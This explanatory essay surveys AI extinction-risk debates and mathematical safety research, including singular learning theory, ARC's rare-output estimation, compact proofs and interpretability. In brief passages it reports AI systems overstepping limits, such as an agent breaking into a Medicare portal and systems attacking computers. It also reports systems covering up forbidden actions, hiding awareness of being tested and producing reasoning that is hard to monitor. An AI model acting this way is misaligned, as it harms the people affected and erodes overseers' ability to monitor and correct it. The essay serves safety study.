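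Action may not depend on settling the probability of extinction. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes the deliberately minimal argument that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving is a credible near-term risk, and that credible near-term risks of extinction call for urgent research and precautions. This should persuade anyone who accepts the 1%, and about half of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least 10% in answer to their broader question. It will not persuade the commenter who brought up mammals, and it leaves open which precautions are worth taking. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

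### The case for putting present harms first

Some critics would object to the attention given to extinction risk even if the risk were real. Their argument goes back at least to May 2023, when leading AI scientists signed a statement that called for making extinction risk a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) responded that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it.

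The incidents of 2026 gave supporters of this view new examples. Zack Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses an OpenAI agent that broke into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. He considers the real danger mundane, and thinks the labs make it worse by fixating on a future "machine god". Benthall, too, thinks ordinary harms are far more likely than extinction, and he notes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

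Alexander has good answers to the charge of salesmanship. The researchers in the 2024 survey mostly had no company to promote, and several company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. He also thinks frightening people would be an incredibly dumb way to sell a product. But if newspapers and legislators have limited time, a sincere warning about extinction uses it up just as a cynical one would. Alexander's evidence is about motives, so it doesn't show that the warnings aren't a distraction.

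The philosopher Huw Price (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to commentary that dismissed the danger as "purely hypothetical". He had a point, because any disaster is hypothetical before it happens, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Critch and Tsimerman write that leaving other ethical problems out of their paper is not a judgement on how much those problems matter.

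The two sides also have more in common than their tone suggests. Lazar and colleagues worry about the people who control technology, a concern that covers three of Critch and Tsimerman's five classes (states, institutions and individuals). Limits on automated weapons would help prevent the drone war and also protect people in current wars. Working out how to keep an AI agent from breaking into a Medicare portal would solve a present problem, and might also teach researchers something about controlling a much more capable system.

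## The case that mathematics can help make superintelligence safe

Someone who accepts that AI might kill everyone may still doubt that mathematicians can do much about it. Most of them have never trained a neural network, and few know anything about drones or pathogens. Tsimerman's case for recruiting them comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody yet has the ideas needed to make a safe superintelligence.
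2. Mathematicians are used to working on problems whose answers nobody knows.
3. A precise theory can apply to systems that nobody has built yet, while a test covers only what the testers tried.
4. So mathematicians can help make superintelligence safe, and more of them should try.

Tsimerman gave the first two premises in his interview with Be Giant, where he said that not yet knowing the answers is "where mathematicians are extremely comfortable". The third draws partly on his TIME essay, published online on November 30, in which he calls mathematics "critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a problem or technology". The contrast with testing comes from the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders consider testing crucial for finding failures, but write that it "cannot establish that important classes of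 problems are absent".

### Missing ideas, and who might find them

People who have worked on the problem for longer than Tsimerman agree with his first premise. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, acknowledges in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that there are no known technical solutions for ensuring that powerful AI systems interact with the world as intended. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the AI companies' own alignment plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. This is weaker than saying the plans will fail, but it is enough to support the premise, because a company about to build a superintelligence ought to have a good reason to think it safe.

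The second premise is less certain. Mathematicians are comfortable working without answers, but they usually know exactly what the question is. André and Oort had stated their conjecture precisely long before Tsimerman worked on it. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a discussion that an academic mathematician started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suspects that many problems in safety theory are either ill-defined or intractable. An example is how a program should reason about what would happen if it gave an output that it will not give. If the program's code determines its output, any other output is logically impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. The commenter thinks that even listing the properties a good answer must have will take philosophical progress.

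Another commenter in the same discussion says a mathematics professor's job is to invent new languages for things nobody could see before. O-minimality is a good example, since logicians had to decide what "tame" should mean before anyone could prove theorems about tame shapes. But only some mathematicians do this kind of work, and MAISI will need to find them.

This approach has also been tried before. Another participant recalls that in the early 2010s, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said alignment was more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and tried to divide it into problems that mathematicians would enjoy. The institute later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. Its failure suggests that attractive problems and clever people are not enough, but it doesn't show that the approach is hopeless, because the institute was one small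 organisation working before today's language models existed. Critch worked there for two years, so he is presumably aware of this.

If Tsimerman's own forecasts are right, it isn't obvious why anyone should recruit mathematicians now. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him from an interview the day after the July press conference. He said he was trying to direct people into AI safety "as much as I can", but also that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". The best reason to recruit them is probably that someone still has to decide what to prove. Developers who let an untrusted system choose the definition of safety would be giving away the most important decision. RESI plans to use AI agents throughout its research, including for writing and checking proofs, which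 would leave people mainly to judge whether the definitions capture what they care about.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers give an AI agent $n$ randomly chosen tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If it behaves dangerously in a fraction $p$ of such tasks, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean trials, then, the engineers can be 95% confident that the agent behaves dangerously less than once in a thousand tasks. If customers then give it a billion tasks, it could still behave dangerously in up to a million of them. To get the bound down to one in a billion, the engineers would need three billion clean trials. Even that bound would hold only for the same agent and the same mix of tasks, so they would need new trials for a more capable successor, or if people began using the old agent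 for something new.

Irving expects a further problem once models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can mostly judge and correct a model's output. Afterwards, the feedback used to train new models will increasingly depend on older models. A clean record in trials will then be much weaker evidence of safety, because the people or programs marking the trials may not have recognised a dangerous act.

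Theory can sometimes apply to systems that nobody has built yet. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that no engine can turn more than a certain fraction of its heat into useful work, whatever its design. In modern notation the limit is $1-T_c/T_h$, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the absolute temperatures of the hot source and the cold surroundings. It applies to diesel engines and nuclear power stations, which nobody had thought of in 1824. RESI's founders propose to investigate systems that don't exist yet in a similar way, by studying the principles and constraints that any such system would have to satisfy.

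But Carnot's limit applies to later engines because they all obey thermodynamics. A theorem about superintelligence will apply to a real system only if that system meets the theorem's assumptions, and somebody will have to check that, partly by testing. The third premise is therefore true but limited, because a theory would change what developers need to test, but they would still need to test.

### Guarantees on the model of cryptography

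Theory might give developers a guarantee that a system is safe, evidence about how likely it is to be safe, or a clear definition of what "safe" means. RESI mainly wants guarantees, though it wants definitions too. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented a way to prove a claim without revealing anything else; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start the institute. They want developers to specify safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees can be analysed before release. They call this "safe by design", and their main precedent is cryptography.

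For most of history people invented codes by ingenuity, other people broke them, and the inventors patched them. The change came when researchers defined what it would mean for a code to be secure. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the standard definition in the 1980s, and one version of it takes the form of a game. An attacker chooses two messages. A referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and shows the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has

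$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter.

Under this definition, a secure public-key encryption scheme has to use fresh randomness every time it encrypts a message. Anyone can encrypt a message in such a scheme, though only the owner of a secret key can decrypt one. If a message always produced the same output, an attacker could encrypt both messages and see which result matched the output they were given, however hard that output was to decode.

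Cryptographers then prove that a particular scheme meets the definition. They show how to turn any attacker who wins the game into a fast method for solving a mathematical problem that people have long failed to solve quickly, often one related to factoring large numbers. The proof guarantees security only if the problem really is hard.

RESI's founders point out that the inventions of modern cryptography have withstood decades of attack. That record began to look less reassuring in December 2026. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a US government statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed a few days later that they had separately found such weaknesses. They have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether a problem thought to be hard turned out to be easy or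 the flaw was narrower.

If a proof of security assumes that a problem is too hard to solve, and someone then solves it, the proof remains correct but no longer protects anyone. This matters for RESI's plans because such a guarantee is least reliable against a system that is better at mathematics than any human. Some guarantees don't have this weakness. A one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length, hides everything but the message's length, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. But it is inconvenient, because the two parties must share a new secret key as long as everything they want to send. Guarantees strong enough for superintelligence may be similarly inconvenient.

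Defining safety is also likely to be harder than defining secrecy. A cryptographer can say exactly what the attacker is trying to learn, but nobody has an equally exact account of what a superintelligence must not do. The encryption program is short enough to analyse line by line, whereas a superintelligence's weights would come from training rather than from a designer.

ARIA is also looking for guarantees. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a world in which guarantees of correctness and fail-safety allow AI to work where people must now oversee every step. The usual proposal combines a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a program that checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the model is right. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, the model would describe how the grid's frequency responds to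 supply and demand, and the specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

Critics doubt that such models are available for most of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. A reader replied that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday experience. That may be so, but nobody can calculate from those laws how an immune system will respond to a new drug. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the better reply that the model need not be as precise or complete as possible. If the system detects an anomaly, it can shut down or hand over to a trustworthy backup.

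This works well for a grid, where engineers know roughly what normal operation looks like and already have backup controllers. It is much less convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, because somebody would have to write down in advance which effects on those people are acceptable.

### Higher confidence, and clearer definitions

Irving's new organisation, Resolution, expects less from theory than RESI does. It launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later, after its staff learned that a formal verification start-up was already using that name, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Its founders come from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to neural networks. They aim for "higher confidence" in alignment, not certainty, and divide their effort among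 theoretical and experimental approaches, all of which could fail.

A made-up example shows how theory could raise confidence without proving anything. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a new system is aligned. A theory predicts that a certain pattern will appear among the weights of 90% of aligned systems but only 30% of misaligned ones. If they look and find the pattern, Bayes's rule gives

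$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pattern}) = \frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3} = 75\%.$$

If they don't find it, the probability drops to 12.5%. The theory supplies the 90% and 30% figures. Without it, developers would have to estimate them by examining many superintelligences already known to be aligned or misaligned, which nobody can do. But if the theory is wrong about those figures, the 75% is wrong too.

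Resolution has US$160 million to spend on this, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, which also gave MAISI its first US$10 million, so the two grants reflect one funder's judgement. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution commits to either speeding up progress towards higher-confidence alignment or finding evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. The second outcome could be just as valuable, because a convincing demonstration that nobody can make a certain kind of system safe would be a strong argument for the treaty that Tsimerman thinks would do more than mathematics.

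A good definition can help even before anyone has proved a theorem with it. For example, two engineers may both require that an AI system not resist being switched off, but interpret this differently. One may mean that the system never disables the switch, and the other that it does nothing to make its operators less likely to use the switch. A system that talks its operators out of switching it off passes the first engineer's test and fails the second's. Until the engineers agree on a definition, their results will appear to conflict even when both have tested the system properly.

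MAISI seems closer to Resolution than to RESI. According to Hemmadi, it wants reusable methods for putting numbers on AI's risks. Those numbers would be a form of evidence, and methods that other researchers can reuse will need clear definitions. Tsimerman is also asking for evidence when he asks how to extract what a network has learned from its "pile of numbers." None of this amounts to a guarantee. Cohen wrote in July that Tsimerman wanted to make "absolutely sure" AI won't lead to our extinction, but the wording is Cohen's, and he was describing the job at OpenAI.

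### What a 0.1% cut in the risk is worth

Even if theory gives no guarantee, a small reduction in the risk might justify the effort. Gowers, who agrees that mathematicians' training suits them to the work, illustrates this with a calculation. If they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. With about 8.3 billion people alive,

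$$0.001 \times 8.3\times10^9 = 8.3\times10^6.$$

The expected number of lives saved is an average over possible outcomes. Here, the mathematicians' work would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everybody, and otherwise would make no difference to whether humanity survived. The 0.1% must mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall in risk from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians removed only a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number would be 830,000.

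Gowers's 0.1% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real figure. With a cut of one in a million, the same calculation gives about 8,000 lives saved for US$10 million, or roughly $1,200 a life. That would still be an excellent result, since the best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. With a cut of one in a hundred million, it gives 83 lives at about $120,000 each, and the money would do far more good spent on mosquito nets. The size of the cut is an input to the calculation, so it has to be estimated some other way.

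Breaking the number into parts shows what someone has to believe to accept it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone unless researchers find some missing piece of theory, a 1% chance that MAISI's visitors find it, and a 10% chance that the frontier labs then use it in time. Multiplying these gives a one in 10,000 chance that the visitors' work prevents extinction, or 830,000 lives saved in expectation. To reach Gowers's figure with the other two numbers unchanged, the visitors would need a 10% chance of finding the missing piece, which seems a lot to expect from thirty newcomers in a semester. All these inputs are guesses, but people can argue about each one separately.

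MAISI could also raise the risk, for example if some of the professors who came to learn from the labs' engineers stayed on to make the models more capable. One participant in *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* argues that mathematics has so far mainly made the situation worse, by helping developers build more capable systems with little regard for whether anyone can control them. If MAISI had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by two in a million, the expected result would be about 1,700 deaths.

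## Mathematics of what a neural network has learned

The case for MAISI depends on its visitors having mathematics to do. Tsimerman's question about how to read a network's "pile of numbers" is one place to start, and other researchers have already formulated parts of it mathematically. Singular learning theory studies how many settings of a network's weights work about equally well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to calculate a network's average and rare outputs from its weights, without running it. Work on compact proofs aims to prove that a network is accurate, and uses the proof's length to measure how well people understand the network.

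Tsimerman told Be Giant that MAISI would teach newcomers the existing theories, but he named none of these, so all three are best treated as options for MAISI rather than as its programme. They are plausible choices because ARC is nearby and singular learning theory relies on algebraic geometry, which Critch applied to machine-learning models in his doctorate.

### Singular learning theory

Two networks with different weights can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by another weight $b$. Only the product $ab$ matters, so the weights 2 and 3 give the same behaviour as 6 and 1. Textbook statistics assumes that the best weights form a single point with a bowl-shaped loss around it, which is false here. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with models like this one. His central formula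 gives the free energy $F$ of a region of possible weights:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $L$ is the average loss per example at the best weights in the region. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the set of acceptable weights shrinks as we require a loss closer to $L$. The multiplicity $m$, a whole number that is often 1, contributes a smaller correction. The logarithms are natural, and the formula omits terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows.

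A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it on the data. It then gives each region of weights a probability proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the region's free energy, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

We can read $\lambda$ and $m$ off from a volume. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then for small $\varepsilon$

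$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose the right output is always zero. The network that multiplies by $a$ and then $b$ has a loss proportional to $a^2b^2$, which vanishes if either weight is zero. Another network multiplies one input by $a$, multiplies a second, unrelated input by $b$, and adds the results. Its loss is proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which vanishes only if both weights are zero.

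Now let both weights range from −1 to 1 and ask for a loss below $\varepsilon=0.0001$. For $a^2+b^2$ the acceptable weights fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, which is less than 0.01% of the square. For $a^2b^2$ they fill a thin cross along the two axes, with area $4\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$, or 5.6% of the square. Matching these areas to the volume formula gives the coefficients below. The best loss is zero in both cases, so the term $nL$ disappears, and with 10,000 examples the remaining terms are:

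| Loss | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $\lambda\log n$ | $(m-1)\log\log n$ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The difference of 6.8 means that a Bayesian learner who initially thought the two networks equally likely would come to favour the one with loss $a^2b^2$ by a factor of $e^{6.8}$, or about 900. This figure is approximate because the formula omits bounded terms. If every point in the square is equally likely at the start, the exact integrals give a factor of about 630.

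For larger networks, nobody can see the shape of the good region directly. Watanabe's method is to change coordinates until the loss is a product of powers times a factor that is never zero. The loss $a^2b^2$ already has this form. For $a^2+b^2$ we can write $b=sa$, which turns the loss into $a^2(1+s^2)$ and each small piece of area into $|a|\,da\,ds$. The coefficient is one more than the power of $a$ in the area, divided by the power of $a$ in the loss, so $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$. For $a^2b^2$, both variables give $(0+1)/2$, and because they tie, $m=2$. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, a theorem called resolution of singularities. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that the safety organisation Resolution has had AI agents formalise the theorem in Lean.

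A low $\lambda$ can make up for a worse loss while data is scarce. For example, a crude solution might have loss 0.50 and $\lambda=10$, and a more accurate one loss 0.49 and $\lambda=30$. The accurate solution has an advantage of $0.01n$ from its lower loss and a penalty of $20\log n$ from its complexity. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is about 184, so the crude solution is favored. The two are equal at about 20,000 examples, and beyond that the accurate one is favored. This leads to the theory's main prediction, that learning should go in stages, with fairly sudden moves from simple solutions with high loss to complicated ones with low loss.

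The prediction strictly concerns Bayesian learners that see more and more data. Real training adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the loss, and no theorem guarantees that it will pass through the same regions in the same order, so researchers have had to rely on experiments. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised a way to estimate $\lambda$ near a trained network's weights by randomly nudging the weights and measuring the average rise in loss, where a small rise indicates a low $\lambda$.

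Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on toy networks whose good solutions look like the corners of regular polygons. Both Bayesian learning and ordinary training moved from high loss and low complexity towards low loss and high complexity. Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues (2024) then tracked $\lambda$ as a small two-layer language model trained. The model learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. Changes in $\lambda$ coincided with these stages. But $\lambda$ fell along with the loss during one stage, so the trade-off between loss and complexity doesn't explain every stage.

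A shift in $\lambda$ shows that something has changed inside a network, but not what. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that training runs with the same design can end differently, with some networks using tools harmlessly and others possibly becoming deceptive. It asks which measurements tell these outcomes apart, and mentions the loss and local versions of $\lambda$ as candidates. These may not be enough, because an honest network and a deceptive one could have the same loss and the same $\lambda$.

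Researchers working on the theory also hope to control what networks learn. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* compares this to how materials scientists design substances with particular properties. Resolution calls its version "patterning" and, according to Clark, is using the formalised theorem to automate more of the theory behind it. But the evidence so far connects $\lambda$ to stages in small models, not to anything like values in a large one.

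### Calculating averages without running the network

ARC starts from a model's behaviour. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple scheme for making a model safer. Developers build a detector that marks each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They search for inputs on which the average mark is high, while training the model to lower that average.

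A clean test record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, and so is an average estimated by running the model. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million and its developers run 100,000 random tests. Nine times out of ten they will see no failures and estimate the rate as zero. Otherwise they will see at least one failure and estimate a rate at least ten times too high. To get within about 10% of the true rate, they would need around 100 million tests. Training has the same problem, because a failure that never appears in the sample does not change the weights.

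ARC wants to calculate such averages from the weights. It has made most progress with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by weights, and then applies a fixed function. ARC mostly uses the ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into zero. If the input $Z$ to a ReLU follows the standard Gaussian bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is

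$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40.$$

Nobody had to draw a sample to get this number. The variance of the output is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}$, or about 0.34.

The average is harder to compute in the next layer. Suppose the input to a unit there is twice one such output minus a second, independent output. This total has mean $0.40\times(2-1)=0.40$ and variance $0.34\times(4+1)=1.70$. If we treat it as Gaussian and apply a second ReLU, the same kind of integral gives an average of 0.74, but the true average is 0.65. The estimate is too high because the total isn't Gaussian, and a method that tracks only means and variances can't correct for that.

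ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks more of the distribution's shape. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, starting with the mean, then the variances and correlations, then measures of lopsidedness and subtler departures from a bell curve. The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time, computing each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Wide layers help because a sum of many small contributions is closer to a bell curve than a sum of two.

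Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that this can take less time than sampling. For a network of fixed depth with $n$ units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/n$. The proof covers functions built from polynomials, so Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks by comparing their estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs.

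In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that the method is often slower in running time because ARC hasn't tuned it for the hardware.

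The results for rare outputs matter more for safety. In that experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a switch that turned on only above a threshold of 3, then estimated how often it would turn on. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, their method estimated probabilities of about two in a million to within 30%. Running the network 5,695 times would give only a 1% chance of seeing such an event even once. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer still.

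All these networks were untrained, with random weights. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which showed that the approach can work for training, though slightly less efficiently than the usual method. The estimates are reliable for random networks because random weights have no hidden pattern, but training creates patterns, and a dangerous behaviour would be one of them.

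ARC has its own evidence that trained networks are hard to understand. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights, but they failed to understand another with 432 despite substantial effort.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes giving the estimator "advice" about patterns in the weights and updating it as training adds them. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer explains why ARC wants to watch training instead of inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If an algorithm could be hidden that well in a network's weights, inspecting them after training would be hopeless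 in the worst case, but someone who had watched the algorithm form might still know what was there.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer's example is the share of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and find 520 with an even number. Extrapolating from the sample gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator might instead start by assuming that half of all numbers qualify and that checking one number gives no information about another. The checks then settle only the 1,000 numbers sampled, so the estimate moves from 50% to about 50.000002%. If that starting assumption were wrong, ARC would expect there to be a reason, which someone could supply as advice.

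This belief leads to the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any network design, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Many mathematicians may find the problem attractive because it is well defined: they can choose a design and try to prove the principle for it or find a counterexample. ARC has also made a version of the problem into a public contest. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) describes an entry for which Henry directed the research and Claude wrote the code.

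Nobody can deduce from a network's weights what inputs it will receive, such as how often people will ask it for help with homework, which leaves another gap in the plan. Winer would measure this from data. If the inputs come from a bell curve with an unknown mean, for example, ARC could estimate the mean from samples and calculate the rest. He considers this acceptable because natural data isn't designed to fool anyone, unlike a model, which training may have shaped to fool its developers. But a growing share of models' input comes from other models, and some people plant misleading text, so this assumption is less safe than it sounds. Winer also says he can't begin to explain how another part of the plan would detect good outputs produced for bad reasons. Outside critics and a former ARC researcher doubt that the plan as a whole will succeed.

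### Proofs short enough to need understanding

ARC's theorem covers an average over random networks and guarantees nothing about any particular one. If a particular network is small enough, anyone can prove its exact accuracy by running it on every possible input and counting the correct answers. Such a proof is very long, and producing it requires no understanding of how the network works.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read a list of numbers and output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A proof shorter than one that checks every list has to cover many lists at once, so it has to use some fact about how the network finds the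 answer.

These networks use a single attention step. The network gives each number in the list a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into shares of attention, $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. It then predicts an answer from a mixture of the numbers in those proportions. The researchers inspected the network and found that larger numbers get higher scores and that the network copies whatever it attends to.

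Here is a simplified version of how this shortens the proof. Suppose that the largest number's score beats each of the other three by at least 5. Its share of attention is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{-5}} \approx 98\%.$$

If each number's weight in the answer is proportional to its share, the largest number must have the most weight, whatever the other three are. Each score depends only on the number being scored and the last number in the list, so a prover can check all the gaps between scores using $64^2=4,096$ scores, without running the network on millions of lists.

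This argument may not cover lists where the scores are close, perhaps because they contain both 40 and 41. The prover then has to count those lists as possible mistakes even if the network gets every one right, so the proven accuracy is lower than the true accuracy. Proofs are useful for measuring understanding because only someone who has found the real mechanism can get a nearly exact bound from a short proof. A person with no explanation can still get an exact bound from a very long proof, or a useless bound from a very short one.

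Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter bounds. In 2024, Wilson Wu, later a lead author of ARC's paper, and colleagues used the same test on networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier published explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee, which is a good argument for the method, because an explanation that is merely plausible fails the test.

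The main obstacle is noise. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that serve no apparent purpose, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that their effects all add up in the same direction. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but they add up to 1 if they all have the same sign. Over several layers these worst cases compound until the bound is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues identified this as a key challenge for the approach.

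ARC avoids the problem by assuming that such errors are unrelated unless someone finds a reason why they would be correlated. Its estimates can therefore be accurate even when the best available proof guarantees almost nothing. But the assumption could be wrong in the case that matters most, where training has combined many small features of the weights into one dangerous behaviour.

Like RESI's guarantees, compact proofs need an exact definition of correct behaviour, which is easy to give for finding the largest number in a list but not for answering a customer harmlessly.

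### Anthropic turns away from complete explanation

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain much larger networks completely by splitting them into understandable components and describing how they interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the preceding year the team had stopped making this its priority. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

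One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has turned out to be very hard to produce. Lindsey also cites urgency. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out what the models were thinking at the time. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

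Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith described it as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. So two of the best-placed groups, both with full access to frontier models, have moved away from the most literal way of answering Tsimerman's question.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first copy takes a list of numbers recorded inside the original model as it runs, and writes a description in ordinary language. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the original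 numbers.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. That was useful because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. But the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. The two copies could end up with wording that lets one reconstruct the numbers but misleads a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

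Of the three mathematical approaches, compact proofs suffer most from the difficulty that Anthropic met, because a short proof needs a good explanation of the model, and the team found large models very hard to explain. Singular learning theory doesn't need such an explanation, since researchers can estimate $\lambda$ without knowing what any weight does. ARC doesn't need people to understand a network either, provided a computer can find the right advice. That could be difficult, because patterns were hard to find even in a network of 432 weights.

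Some researchers think the big teams gave up on complete explanation just as it was becoming easier. The supposed obstacle was superposition, in which a network has more concepts than neurons, so each neuron (a single unit of the network) serves several unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its own evidence. The classic example is an image network called InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. He reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

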